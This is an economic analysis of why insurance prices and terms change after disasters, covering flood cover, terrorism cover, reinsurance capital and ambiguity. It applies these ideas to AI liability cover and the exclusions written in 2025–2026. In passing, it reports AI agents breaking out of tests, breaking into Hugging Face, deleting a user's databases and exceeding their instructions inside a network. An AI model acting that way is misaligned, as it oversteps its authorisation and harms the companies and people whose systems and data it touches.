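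This view could explain why a near miss might move prices a great deal without causing a loss. It also explains why neglect makes the eventual loss larger, since the bank would not have sold so many claims if anyone had thought of a recession. An insurer with silent AI cover could likewise have promised more than it can pay in an outcome it never considered.

Gennaioli and colleagues assume neglect and model its effects, so their model isn't evidence that it exists. They assume that people can't think of the third outcome and that investors care only about the worst case they can imagine, though they report similar results with less extreme investors. As evidence of neglect, they cite the surprise of 2007, when few if any Wall Street professionals had expected house prices to fall so fast, and similar surprises in the early 1990s and 2008.

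### Flood insurance after the water recedes

The best evidence of forgetting comes from American homeowners. Their ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so those who want flood cover have to decide each year whether to buy it separately. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a community that has just flooded. Because the terms stay almost the same, a rise in sales after a flood must mean that buyers have changed their minds.

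Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied sales of flood insurance from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. About 92% of the counties in his data had at least one. He compared the number of policies per person in each community with the number in the year before a flood, allowing for lasting differences between communities and for changes that affected a whole state. The year in which a community floods is largely a matter of chance, so the flood itself probably caused any change that followed.

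The number of flood insurance policies in a community showed no trend before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When the same community flooded again, the pattern repeated.

Gallagher then looked at communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television channels as a flooded one. Television stations in areas with a flood carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Sales in the dry communities rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in the flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years. The effect was no larger in communities closer to the flood, or when the flood hit the county whose past floods most closely matched their own.

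These homeowners did not consider how relevant the news was to their own risk. Disputed results suggest that investors were more discriminating after Three Mile Island, selling shares in utilities with the same make of reactor more heavily than shares in other utilities.

A homeowner who knew the full history of local floods would have reacted less strongly and for longer. With a 50-year record, one more flood adds about 2 percentage points to the estimated yearly chance, and 1.7 of them remain nine years later. If the homeowner instead gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it, even a long record counts for no more than ten years of evidence. A new flood then adds 10 points at once, but only 3.9 of them remain after nine years. The 10% figure is only an illustration. Gallagher found that models with some discounting of this kind fitted the sales figures best, while models with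 full memory predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. He therefore interprets the pattern as learning combined with forgetting.

Gallagher can't rule out other explanations. The availability heuristic would produce the same pattern without any learning. Communities could also forget because people move away and newcomers never hear about the old floods. Consistent with this, sales fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But this explanation also predicts that counties with many new arrivals would respond more strongly to a flood, and they did not. Gallagher had only totals for each community, so he couldn't check whether the people who dropped their insurance were the ones who had bought it after the flood.

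Forgetting may also depend on how close together the events are. In another study, people who learned about a cluster of cancer cases revised their beliefs roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Gallagher (2014) points out that the cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas floods are spread over decades. The AI incidents of 2026 came within months of each other, so people might find it easier to combine the evidence from them than from floods.

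Insurers probably forget more slowly than homeowners do, since they keep records and pay specialists to study them. Kousky describes the hurricane deductibles that insurers introduced after Hurricane Andrew as a lasting legacy of the storm. Insurers were still reducing their exposure on the Gulf Coast years after Katrina, and in February 2010 Farmers announced that it would drop more than 10,000 customers in coastal Alabama. This is some evidence against the claim that markets forget disasters, at least for insurers. However, they may have kept cutting because they thought the risk was still growing.

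### Terrorism cover before 11 September 2001

The way American insurers handled terrorism before 2001 gives more support to the claim that markets ignore a disaster until it strikes. Kousky writes that academics and some officials had discussed catastrophic attacks well before then. Insurers still did not exclude terrorism from their contracts, so a policy on an office building covered it automatically.

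Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers also seem to have charged little or nothing for the possibility of a very large terrorist attack. Warren Buffett, whose company owned the reinsurer General Re, admitted to his shareholders that General Re had "either overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large-scale terrorism losses" when setting prices. The attacks ranked with Hurricane Andrew as the costliest insured events up to that time. Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, called the scale of the threat they revealed "previously inconceivable".

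Whether this was neglect depends on what warnings insurers had. They had seen the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and frequent attacks on American interests abroad. Britain had also set up a government-backed pool for terrorism risks after a series of attacks in London in the early 1990s. Reinsurers work across borders, so they almost certainly knew that private insurers in another rich country did not carry this risk alone.

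Terrorist attacks in North America were rare, and governments kept much of what they knew about terrorists secret. Experts had imagined catastrophic attacks but could not necessarily say how likely one was. Insurers had much less reason to expect the loss of both World Trade Center towers than another large bomb.

Insurers could not have known the right premium for a catastrophic attack, but they had enough evidence to know it wasn't zero. By this standard, they neglected the general risk of large attacks, although the full extent of the loss on 11 September was new information. Buffett's verbs "overlook" and "dismiss" also fit different mechanisms, since an insurer can overlook a risk by never thinking of it, like the investors in Gennaioli and colleagues' model, or dismiss it by thinking of it and placing it below the threshold.

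### The exclusions and the federal backstop

After the September 11 attacks, reinsurers began excluding terrorism from the policies they renewed for 2002, and 45 states then allowed ordinary insurers to do the same. For months, commercial customers could rarely buy terrorism cover even at very high prices, and Swiss Re questioned whether terrorism was insurable at all. Within a few months, insurers had gone from including the cover automatically to refusing to sell it, as one might expect if the risk had suddenly crossed a threshold. But they had also just paid out enormous sums, so part of the cutback may have been due to their loss of capital.

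In the autumn of 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and gave them a federal backstop in return. When the government declares that an attack qualifies, each insurer pays its losses up to a deductible and a share of those above it. The government pays the rest, up to a limit. If the deductible were $100m and the insurer's share 10%, for example, an insurer with $300m of losses would pay $120m and the government $180m. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the backstop, but the government may recover its costs afterwards through a surcharge of up to 3% on commercial policies.

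Insurers returned to the market but remained cautious about risks that the government didn't share. According to Kousky, 90% of insurers in 2004 sold cover for attacks covered by the Act, but only 40% did so for other attacks. Congress had meant the programme to be temporary but extended it several times.

Insurers had therefore not gone back to including terrorism cover at no charge, and their customers had not forgotten the risk. The share of companies with terrorism insurance rose from 27% in 2003 to 61% in 2009, whereas most of a flood's effect on insurance purchases among the homeowners Gallagher studied would have faded after that long. Falling premiums may explain much of the increase, because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act did not cap prices and many companies at first went without cover because they found it too expensive. Premiums could have fallen because fear faded, but the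 government had also taken on part of the largest losses, and modelling firms had learned more about the risk.

### When it is reasonable to ignore a remote risk

The people and companies in these examples may have been sensible to ignore the risk. It takes time and money to find out how likely a loss is and whether a premium is fair. In Kunreuther and Pauly's first paper, someone who knows neither can ignore insurance, investigate, or buy from the first insurer they find. Investigating is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve their decision enough to justify the time and money, and for a very unlikely loss it usually isn't. A later article, *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly 2004), attributes the threshold to the time and money needed to investigate, so people can ignore rare disasters without making any mistake in their reasoning.

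A company with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $5m has an expected loss of $500 a year, so it would be hard to justify paying a consultant $20,000 to study the risk unless the loss would ruin the company. An insurer with 10,000 such customers expects to pay out $5m a year, so the same study would be a bargain. The cost of studying a risk can excuse a small business that never thought about terrorism in 2001, but it is a much weaker excuse for General Re.

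The difficulty of learning about a risk doesn't fully excuse homeowners either. In the areas of the United States most at risk, fewer than 60% of homeowners buy flood insurance, even though premiums cover only two-thirds of the cost of their claims, according to *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*. These homeowners can easily find out about the risk and the insurance, because flood maps are free and insurers earn a fee for every policy they sell, which gives them a reason to tell people about it.

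Lowering the estimated probability of a disaster during quiet years is not necessarily a mistake, since Bayes' rule does the same. Guttentag and Herring note that after a long enough gap, someone who applies the rule could behave just like someone who has forgotten the last disaster. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper, points out that when probabilities are very uncertain, simple rules that deliberately disregard some information can also do better than rules that try to weight all of it properly. An underwriter who tried to respond to every warning about a possible disaster might set worse prices than one who ignored most of them.

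But a simple rule can also be cautious. An insurer that doesn't want to pay to study a risk can exclude it or set a low limit on claims, and both are much cheaper than building a model. Buffett similarly wrote after the attacks that insurers should accept only risks they can properly evaluate. An insurer following this advice in 2000 would have had to sell policies without terrorism coverage to customers who could get that coverage elsewhere at no visible extra cost.

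## Telling new information from earlier neglect and from scarce capital

A third view is that premiums rise after disasters mainly because insurers have lost capital. They may then charge more even if they learned nothing new from the disaster and had not neglected the risk beforehand.

The $1.6m premium from the earlier example would rise to $2.6m either if an incident convinced the insurer that a loss was three times as likely or if a disaster elsewhere made capital twice as expensive. Other customers' premiums can help distinguish these cases, because more expensive capital also raises premiums for customers whose own risk hasn't changed.

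### Why insurers don't quickly replace lost capital

Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of capital and sets aside $20m for each policy of this kind, so it can sell 50. If a hurricane costs it $400m, it can sell only 30. When many insurers are in the same position, customers compete for the remaining cover and the price goes up.

The shortage would soon end if investors supplied new money at the old price, but *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) gives several reasons why they may not. Managers know more about their company's position than outside investors do, so its share price tends to fall when it announces a sale of new shares. Managers may also be reluctant to give up some control. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Jeremy Stein pointed out that these obstacles would hardly matter if a reinsurer could build up an enormous reserve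 in advance. But holding such a reserve is also expensive, because the interest is subject to tax twice in the United States and shareholders may worry that managers with billions to spare will use the money to back underpriced policies.

A company that still has plenty of capital can profit when others are short of it. In 1996 Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway agreed to reinsure the California Earthquake Authority, a state fund, for 6.3 times the expected loss, according to *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999). When Berkshire announced the contract, its market value rose almost $300m more than the movement of the stock market would explain. Investors apparently thought the premium was far higher than Berkshire needed to bear the risk. Buffett had told them that Berkshire had an advantage over other reinsurers because it could offer enormous amounts of cover. Froot argues that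 this would be no advantage if those competitors could raise money whenever they needed it.

### Comparing contracts for different disasters

From 1992 to 1994, catastrophes cost American insurers $38.6 billion in 1994 dollars, more than in the previous 43 years combined. Reinsurance prices more than doubled over the same three years. Insurers bought less reinsurance at the higher price, which suggests that reinsurers were offering less. Greater demand alone would have raised both the price and the amount bought.

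Learning could have produced the same figures, though. Froot and O'Connell measured the price of a contract as its premium divided by its expected loss, and the quantity of reinsurance as the expected loss itself. They had to calculate expected losses for every year from the same long-run record of disasters. If reinsurers decided that hurricanes were twice as likely and doubled the premium, the measured price would double, even though they were charging the same amount per dollar of loss they now expected to pay. An insurer that responded by accepting a higher deductible would also seem to be buying less protection, although on the new estimate it might be buying as much as before.

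Froot and O'Connell separated the effect of new information from the effect of lost capital by comparing contracts that covered different disasters. Reinsurers may learn a lot about hurricanes from one in Florida, but they should learn very little about earthquakes in California. If they raise prices because of what they learned, only insurers exposed to hurricanes should pay more. If they raise prices because they lost capital, insurers exposed only to earthquakes should pay more too, since the same capital backs both kinds of contract.

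They used 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter had arranged for 37 insurers between 1970 and 1994. A contract of this type might cover $100m of an insurer's losses from a single catastrophe after the first $200m. The difficulty was that it covered every kind of natural disaster for one premium, so nobody had recorded how much of that premium was for hurricanes and how much for earthquakes. The researchers had to estimate each contract's exposure:

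1. They used industry records going back to 1949 to estimate how often earthquakes, fires, hurricanes, winter storms and other windstorms struck each of five regions, and how large the losses were. They adjusted old losses for inflation and for changes in the property at risk, such as the growth of California, Florida and Texas.
2. They simulated 1,250 years of disasters with those frequencies and sizes.
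3. They worked out what each contract would have paid in each simulated year, assuming that an insurer's share of the losses in a region equalled its share of the market there. An insurer with 10% of a market that suffered a $2.5 billion disaster would lose $250m, for example, and the contract above would pay it $50m.
4. They took the average payment as the contract's expected loss, and the average payment for each kind of disaster as its exposure to that kind.

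They then estimated an equation that has, in simplified form, two terms:

change in price = β × recent losses + γ × exposure × recent losses

Here β measures the price increase that all contracts share after a disaster, and γ measures the additional increase for contracts more exposed to that disaster. Scarce capital should make β positive, and learning about a particular danger should make γ positive.

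Froot and O'Connell measured exposure by region and found that a $10 billion disaster raised the price of all contracts by about 19% over the following year and reduced the quantity of reinsurance by about 5%. The price increase would have been only about 4 percentage points larger for an insurer with the whole market in the affected region than for one with no business there. Reinsurers may still learn something from a hurricane in one region about hurricanes in another, so the researchers also measured exposure by kind of disaster. On that measure, a $10 billion disaster raised prices by over 40% and reduced the quantity by 8% to 16%, and the contracts most exposed to that kind of disaster did not become more expensive than the rest. The researchers found somewhat more evidence of learning when they let the effect of exposure differ between regions, but most of the increase was still common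 to all contracts.

Froot and O'Connell also looked separately at the year after Hurricane Andrew. Reinsurance became much more expensive even for the fourteen insurers with no business in the Southeast, which Stein thought was perhaps the most compelling evidence in the paper. Froot and O'Connell report that prices rose most for the insurers least exposed to hurricanes, but Froot later wrote that they rose most for those with greater exposure, which would be easier to reconcile with learning. This comparison included only five insurers on each side, so it can't support much of a conclusion either way. The increase for insurers with no business in the Southeast doesn't depend on it.

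### How much of the increase lost capital can explain

Errors in estimating exposure make the capital explanation look stronger than it should. If two insurers have the same share of the Californian market but one covers more houses near a fault, the method treats them as equally exposed. When an earthquake raises the price for the more exposed insurer, part of that rise is wrongly counted in the increase shared by all contracts. Stein raised this objection but said he would be very surprised if it explained the whole result. The evidence from insurers with no business in the Southeast supports his view.

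It is harder to rule out that reinsurers learn something general from a disaster. Houses in Homestead, Florida, stood up to Hurricane Andrew's high winds worse than some insurers had expected. A reinsurer could have concluded that its information about buildings was poor everywhere, or that it had relied too much on its loss models, and so charged more for earthquake cover. Froot and O'Connell's method would attribute that price increase to a capital shortage.

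Reinsurers might also have had enough market power to keep prices high without a shortage of capital. Froot takes this possibility seriously because prices fell steeply in 1998 without much new capital. Catastrophe bonds had begun to attract attention in 1997. They accounted for at most a few percent of the market, but the prospect of competition from them may have been enough to bring prices down. But new companies could enter the business, since at least six large reinsurers had opened in Bermuda from 1993 onwards with more than $7 billion of capital. In *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell (1997) found that market power was not a complete explanation.

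The later fall in prices is evidence against learning as the main cause of the earlier rise. By 1998 the ratio of premiums to expected losses had halved from its peak after Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. Under Bayes' rule, six quiet years would lower an estimate of 2.9% only to 2.6%, even for the insurer with the thin record described earlier. But the modelling firms may also have become more optimistic. Between 1997 and 1999 one of them, Applied Insurance Research, changed its hurricane model, which reduced its estimates of rare, large losses for the insurer USAA by 10% to 14%. The firm gave technical reasons for the changes, but Froot wondered whether it would have made them just after another bad storm. Forgetting could therefore explain part of the fall in prices, but a revision of this size is much too small to explain all of it.

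Lost capital was probably the main cause of the price increases in this market, but it may not be the main cause after an AI incident. Froot and O'Connell studied natural disasters, using records of more than 1,100 of them, so insurers could usually learn much less from one more disaster than they would from an AI incident.

### Insurance brokers' shares after 43 catastrophes

Insurers' share prices are a limited test of the capital explanation because they reflect both the large payments insurers make after a disaster and the higher premiums they may charge later. *Large-Scale Disasters and the Insurance Industry* (2008), a study of 20 of the largest disasters, inferred from share prices that investors expected insurers to earn back their losses. It could not determine whether investors expected this to come from higher premiums, more policies sold, or both.

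Insurance brokers earn a commission on premiums and pay none of the claims, so they can gain when prices rise after a catastrophe. If the price of cover rises by 20% and customers buy 5% less of it, for example, commissions rise by 14%. Ragin and Halek (2016), in *Market Expectations Following Catastrophes*, did an event study of brokers' shares around the 43 largest insured catastrophes since 1970. Brokers earned positive abnormal returns on the day of the disaster, and after the 20 largest disasters the gains lasted.

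Brokers would also gain if a disaster frightened people into buying insurance, or if insurers raised premiums because they had revised their estimates of the risk. But brokers' shares rose more when the loss was larger and when insurers had less capital to begin with, which points to scarce capital. Fear and revised risk estimates don't obviously explain the second result, because a disaster is no more frightening or informative when insurers have little capital.

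The study measured investors' expectations rather than later changes in premiums, and investors' first reactions are not always reliable. Ragin and Xu (2019), in *An Ex Post Assessment of Investor Response to Catastrophes*, found that insurers' share returns immediately after a disaster were unrelated to its effect on the insurers' later earnings. Brokers' prospects may be easier to judge than insurers', since investors don't have to estimate claims, but the finding is still a reason to trust Froot and O'Connell's contract data more than the movement of brokers' shares.

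### What insurers charge for not knowing the probability

Market data rarely show an insurer's ambiguity loading separately, because outsiders don't know how uncertain the insurer was. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) instead used surveys that controlled what insurers knew about the risk.

In one survey, underwriters at 43 American insurance companies set premiums for hypothetical risks with a 1% chance of a $1m loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. The researchers told them to leave out expenses and profit. In some versions all experts agreed on the 1%. In others 1% was only the best estimate, and the experts disagreed widely. The researchers varied the size of the loss in a similar way, making it either exactly $1m or anything from nothing to $2m, with $1m as the best estimate. For a leaking underground storage tank, the average answers implied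 these premiums:

| Experts' view of the probability | Size of the loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on 1% | $1m | $17,500 |
| They disagree, with a best estimate of 1% | $1m | $27,000 |
| They agree on 1% | $0 to $2m, with a best estimate of $1m | $24,400 |
| They disagree, with a best estimate of 1% | $0 to $2m, with a best estimate of $1m | $32,300 |

When the loss was exactly $1m, disagreement about its probability raised the premium the underwriters wanted by $9,500, or 54%. The increase was about the same for a risk that the researchers did not name, but only 19% for earthquake damage to a factory, so no single percentage applies to every ambiguous risk. Even with no ambiguity, the underwriters wanted far more than the expected loss of $10,000. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that the underwriters may have ignored the instructions and considered how the new risk would fit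 with those their company already held.

Ambiguity matters most when losses are likely to occur together. In one survey, actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, priced a warranty on a $100 computer repair, with 100,000 units insured. When the units failed independently, the median price was about $1.05 per unit if all experts agreed on a 1% chance of failure and $2 if the probability was ambiguous. When one failure meant that all the units failed, ambiguity raised the median from $1.22 to about $11. An insurer whose customers all use the same AI model faces a risk similar to the $11 case.

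Part of the price increase for independent failures may reflect ordinary caution rather than dislike of ambiguity. If the true chance of failure turns out to be 3% instead of 1%, the insurer has underpriced all 100,000 warranties. Doubt about the probability therefore makes its total losses less predictable, even though the units fail independently. If either all the units fail or none do, the insurer faces a single gamble, and its overall chance of losing is 1% whether or not the experts agree. An insurer that still charges more when the experts disagree must either dislike the ambiguity itself or not believe the 1%.

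One actuary who wrote down the calculations priced a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss at exactly the expected loss of $35,000 when the probability was known, but multiplied that by 1.25 as a "conf factor" when it was ambiguous. Six others, all of whom had received questionnaires with ambiguous probabilities, said they would refuse to insure the risks at all. Reinsurers said in interviews that they would probably still offer cover if experts merely disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, though they might charge more. But they tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact.

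The survey respondents had no money at stake and no competitors who could undercut their prices. Only 40% of the actuaries, 19% of the underwriters and 9% of the reinsurers responded. Real ambiguity loadings might be smaller than those in the surveys, because customers can choose the least worried insurer. They could also be larger, because an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer may each add a loading for the same ambiguity.

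Ambiguity may account for some of what the reinsurance studies attribute to scarce capital. Froot found that premiums were highest, relative to expected losses, for the rarest disasters. The actuaries' answers followed the same pattern. For independent failures with an ambiguous probability, they asked for 1.25 times the expected loss when the chance was 10%, twice when it was 1%, and five times when it was 0.1%. Reinsurers also need to hold a lot of capital for rare, enormous losses, so either ambiguity or scarce capital could explain the high premiums.

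### Six tests

The evidence from floods, terrorism, reactors and reinsurance suggests six questions to ask about any price increase after an incident.

| Test | New information | Earlier neglect | Scarce capital | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence available beforehand? | No, or very little | Yes | Irrelevant | Some, but experts could not agree on what it implied |
| Does the change last? | Yes, until new evidence outweighs it | It fades as people forget | Until insurers rebuild their funds | Until better data arrive |
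| Does it follow exposure to the revealed mechanism? | Closely | Loosely, since it follows attention | No | It is largest where the mechanism is least understood |
| Do near misses count? | Yes | Yes, if people hear about them | No | Yes, if they cast doubt on earlier estimates |
| Do unrelated lines of insurance move too? | No | Rarely | Yes | Only if insurers lose confidence in their models generally |
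| Did insurers lose capital? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |

Several of these predictions overlap. A price that falls back within a few years is consistent with both neglect and scarce capital. The flood insurance sales that Gallagher studied and reinsurance prices after Andrew both declined within a decade, apparently for different reasons. Near misses should move prices whether the cause is new information or earlier neglect, so the fall in house prices in the Florida county that Andrew missed doesn't show which one was responsible. A price increase that corrects earlier neglect could also last, if insurers keep better records than homeowners do. It would then differ from an increase caused by new information only in whether the evidence had been available beforehand.

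The test of unrelated lines comes closest to isolating scarce capital. Scarce capital raises r, the return investors demand, for every policy the insurer sells. If the insurer decides that its AI customers could all claim at once, it raises K, the capital behind the policy, for those customers only. The capital charge rises in this case too, but the cause is learning. An ordinary car policy has so little capital behind it that a higher r barely changes the premium, so the best comparison is with other policies that need a lot of capital, such as earthquake cover.

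Kunreuther and colleagues cite research by Winter and by Doherty and Posey that suggests insurers with too little capital cut back most on the risks they find hardest to estimate. A bad hurricane season that depleted insurers' capital could therefore raise the price of AI cover more than the price of fire cover, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Someone who compared only those two prices might easily mistake the difference for a response to new information about AI.

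A large loss does not necessarily leave insurers short of capital. Insurers affected by the disasters of 2005 and 2012 raised their capital ratios more than other insurers did, but there was no significant increase after the disasters of 2017, according to *US property casualty insurers' responses to mega natural disasters* (2026). The size of a disaster is only a rough guide to whether capital is scarce, and insurers' accounts are better evidence.

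Often more than one explanation is partly right. Neglect, new information and lost capital probably all affected terrorism cover after 2001, for example. Disasters that destroy a lot of insured property tend to be hard to interpret for this reason.

### An AI incident without an insured loss

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters another company's systems, and the price of AI cover then rises even though no insurer has to pay a significant claim. Unless insurers lost capital elsewhere, the remaining explanations are new information, ambiguity, and salience, meaning the attention a vivid event draws to a risk people had neglected.

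An underwriter who has learned something specific about a risk should price customers according to how much it applies to them. If an AI agent broke in with stolen login details, for example, companies that give agents access to many accounts should pay more, and companies that use AI only to draft text should pay about the same as before. An underwriter reacting to salience, meaning how much attention the incident received, would instead raise prices or add exclusions for anything described as AI. An informed underwriter should also adjust prices in response to technical findings that appear months after the headlines or concern an incident that never made the news. Prices that respond only to the amount of news coverage, and drift back when it stops, are more likely to reflect salience.

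Evidence of a risk can be available to a developer before insurers can see it. Anthropic found the earliest of its break-ins three months later, by searching its own records. The evidence had existed since April, but no insurer could have used it. The same disclosure can therefore be a late correction for a developer that had not checked its records and new information for everyone else, as with the shuttle's seals.

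Ambiguity can make prices move in the opposite direction from the risk. Suppose an insurer of the $50m loss can't decide whether the yearly chance is 0.5% or 5% and gives each possibility equal weight. Its best estimate is 2.75%, for an expected loss of $1.375m, and it adds a loading of $0.5m because it is unsure. After a thorough investigation of an incident, it concludes that the chance is 3%. The expected loss rises to $1.5m, but the insurer no longer needs the loading, so the premium falls by $0.375m even though the estimated risk has risen slightly. A vague announcement of the same incident might have led it to keep the loading or increase it. Widely different quotes for the same customer would suggest that insurers are unsure, as would discounts for customers who let the insurer inspect their logs.

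Insurers could run a version of Froot and O'Connell's comparison at their next renewals. They would need to record which customers use AI agents, which models the agents run on and what the agents can access, and compare how terms change for exposed and unexposed customers after each incident. The same capital backs both groups, so a general increase in its cost would largely cancel out. The effects of salience and new information would be harder to separate, because both raise prices for customers who use agents. Insurers might have to follow those customers for several years to see whether the increase fades.

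## How insurers have responded to AI incidents

Insurers began writing AI exclusions in 2025, and the industry's standard exclusions became available in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That summer's incidents therefore can't have caused the exclusions. Since July, insurers have mostly revised policy wording, and there is little sign that they have raised prices because of the incidents.

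### Silent AI cover and its precedent

A cyber policy written without AI in mind will usually pay for a data breach whether or not the breached system used AI. A technology company's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers claims that its work was faulty, may also pay when the fault lies in an AI model. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered by such "silent" policies, which don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026.

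Cyber risk went through the same stage. Traditional policies provided silent cyber cover, insurers responded with increasingly specific exclusions, and a separate market developed for explicit cyber cover, according to the National Law Review. Munich Re put that market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Reuters. Cyber insurers have since added their own exclusions. Policies now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, following bulletins that Lloyd's of London issued in 2022 and 2024, according to Stewarts.

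Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, argues that AI is following the same path faster and less evenly. It adds that AI losses can come from more places, including an employee's use of a chatbot, a supplier's software and a company's own models. That makes it harder to write a narrow exclusion for AI. An AI exclusion could remove coverage for much of a business's everyday work, whereas an exclusion for state-sponsored hacking removes it for only one kind of attack.

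Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, read the policy forms that American insurers filed with regulators (summarised in Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). They found that some insurers exclude AI and some explicitly cover it, but most have taken no position, which makes disputes over claims more likely.

### What the exclusions remove

Some insurers first responded by confirming or adding cover for AI risks. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition confirmed that its policies applied to AI-related security failures and payment instructions faked with AI. Late that year AXA XL added cover for companies that build their own AI applications, including cover for poisoned training data.

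In 2025 Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies, directors' and officers' policies (which protect executives against claims over how they ran the company) and fiduciary policies (which protect the people who manage benefit plans). Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An agent that breaks into a server fits this definition, and a spam filter probably does too. Hinton points out that executives would have no cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating the company's AI capabilities or disclosing too little about its use of AI.

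Verisk's exclusions are narrower but could affect many more customers. Its Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In October 2025 it described three optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business against claims from people it has harmed. Carrier Management gives Verisk's own description of them:

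| Form | Where it applies | What it removes if generative AI caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury means harm such as defamation. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. CG 40 47 would exclude the customer's claim from cover, but CG 40 48 would not. If the shop's AI-written advertisement defamed a competitor, both forms would exclude the claim. CG 35 08 applies to policies that cover harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished, so it could affect a manufacturer whose product injured a buyer because of an AI-generated design.

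None of the three forms alters a cyber policy. They would probably have made little difference to coverage for the break-ins of 2026, which mostly resulted in exposed data, stolen credentials and cleanup costs. They matter more for lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide, because those involve claims of bodily injury.

### From filing an exclusion to refusing a claim

An exclusion costs a customer money only after several steps. The insurer files the form with state regulators, who permit its use. An underwriter then has to attach it to the customer's policy, usually at renewal. Finally, the insurer has to rely on the exclusion to refuse a claim, and a court may have to decide whether the refusal was justified.

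News that insurers are "excluding AI" is often only about filings that let them use an exclusion. American International Group (AIG) and Chubb are among the insurers that can now use the Verisk exclusions. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, as insurers commonly do. If so, AIG's filing doesn't show that the company assessed AI and decided to stop covering it. Berkley wrote its own exclusion, which is better evidence of a deliberate choice but doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies.

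RAND had no data on how often underwriters attach the Verisk forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know either. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most lines. But she also sees reasons for them to hesitate, since a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive to buyers who use AI in everything they do. She knows of no leading court case on how to interpret the new exclusions. The law firm Jones Day notes that courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover.

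Filings can also understate how far insurers are reducing cover for AI. The RAND researchers used filings from the admitted market, where a state licenses insurers and reviews their policy forms, to identify the insurers that exclude AI. Insurers outside that market can change their policies without leaving the same public record. Fenwick warns that an insurer can also reduce cover by redefining a term or adding a question to the application, even if the policy contains no AI exclusion.

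Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Kenneally thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without noticing. She may be right, but her new company sells underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI risk, and she can't have a full count of the exclusions in use if RAND and Verisk don't. Aon's 90% figure suggests that most policies had changed little by October 2026, but Aon is a broker, and brokers also have an interest in keeping exclusions rare.

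### What changed after July 2026

The summer's disclosures raised a problem of definition for cyber insurers. Insurers wrote most cyber policies with a specific security event in mind, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. An AI agent can cause the same loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. In late August, executives and analysts told Reuters that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies and asking whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

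Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data. Because nobody hacked the company and the agent initially had permission to be there, a policy that pays for "unauthorised access" might cover everything the agent did after it exceeded its instructions, or none of it. Coverage is less clear when an agent deletes its own user's databases, as one did at PocketOS in April, than in the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had clearly not authorised the access.

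The insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policy wording applied, and QBE and Beazley were adding cover. QBE's head of cyber said AI amplifies familiar risks, so a conventional cyber incident remains covered even if AI caused it. But some executives were discussing two exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model contributes to losses at many companies at once, and the other when an AI agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

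Verisk told the Wall Street Journal in October that it was considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. Its January forms concern generative AI, and most agents run on generative models, so an insurer could argue that the forms already apply to agents. A separate exclusion would settle that question and could also apply more broadly, for instance to an agent that deletes files or moves money without producing harmful text.

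That same month Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage business at Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. He acknowledged that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new exposures that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work out together.

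Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its opposition to the exclusions is unsurprising. But its threat could send customers from careful insurers to careless ones, a problem that Guttentag and Herring described in banking. Insurers might then keep offering cover they haven't priced, because each is afraid of being the only one to remove it. Marsh may still be right that the exclusions go too far, and an insurer that keeps the cover could be better informed than one that removes it.

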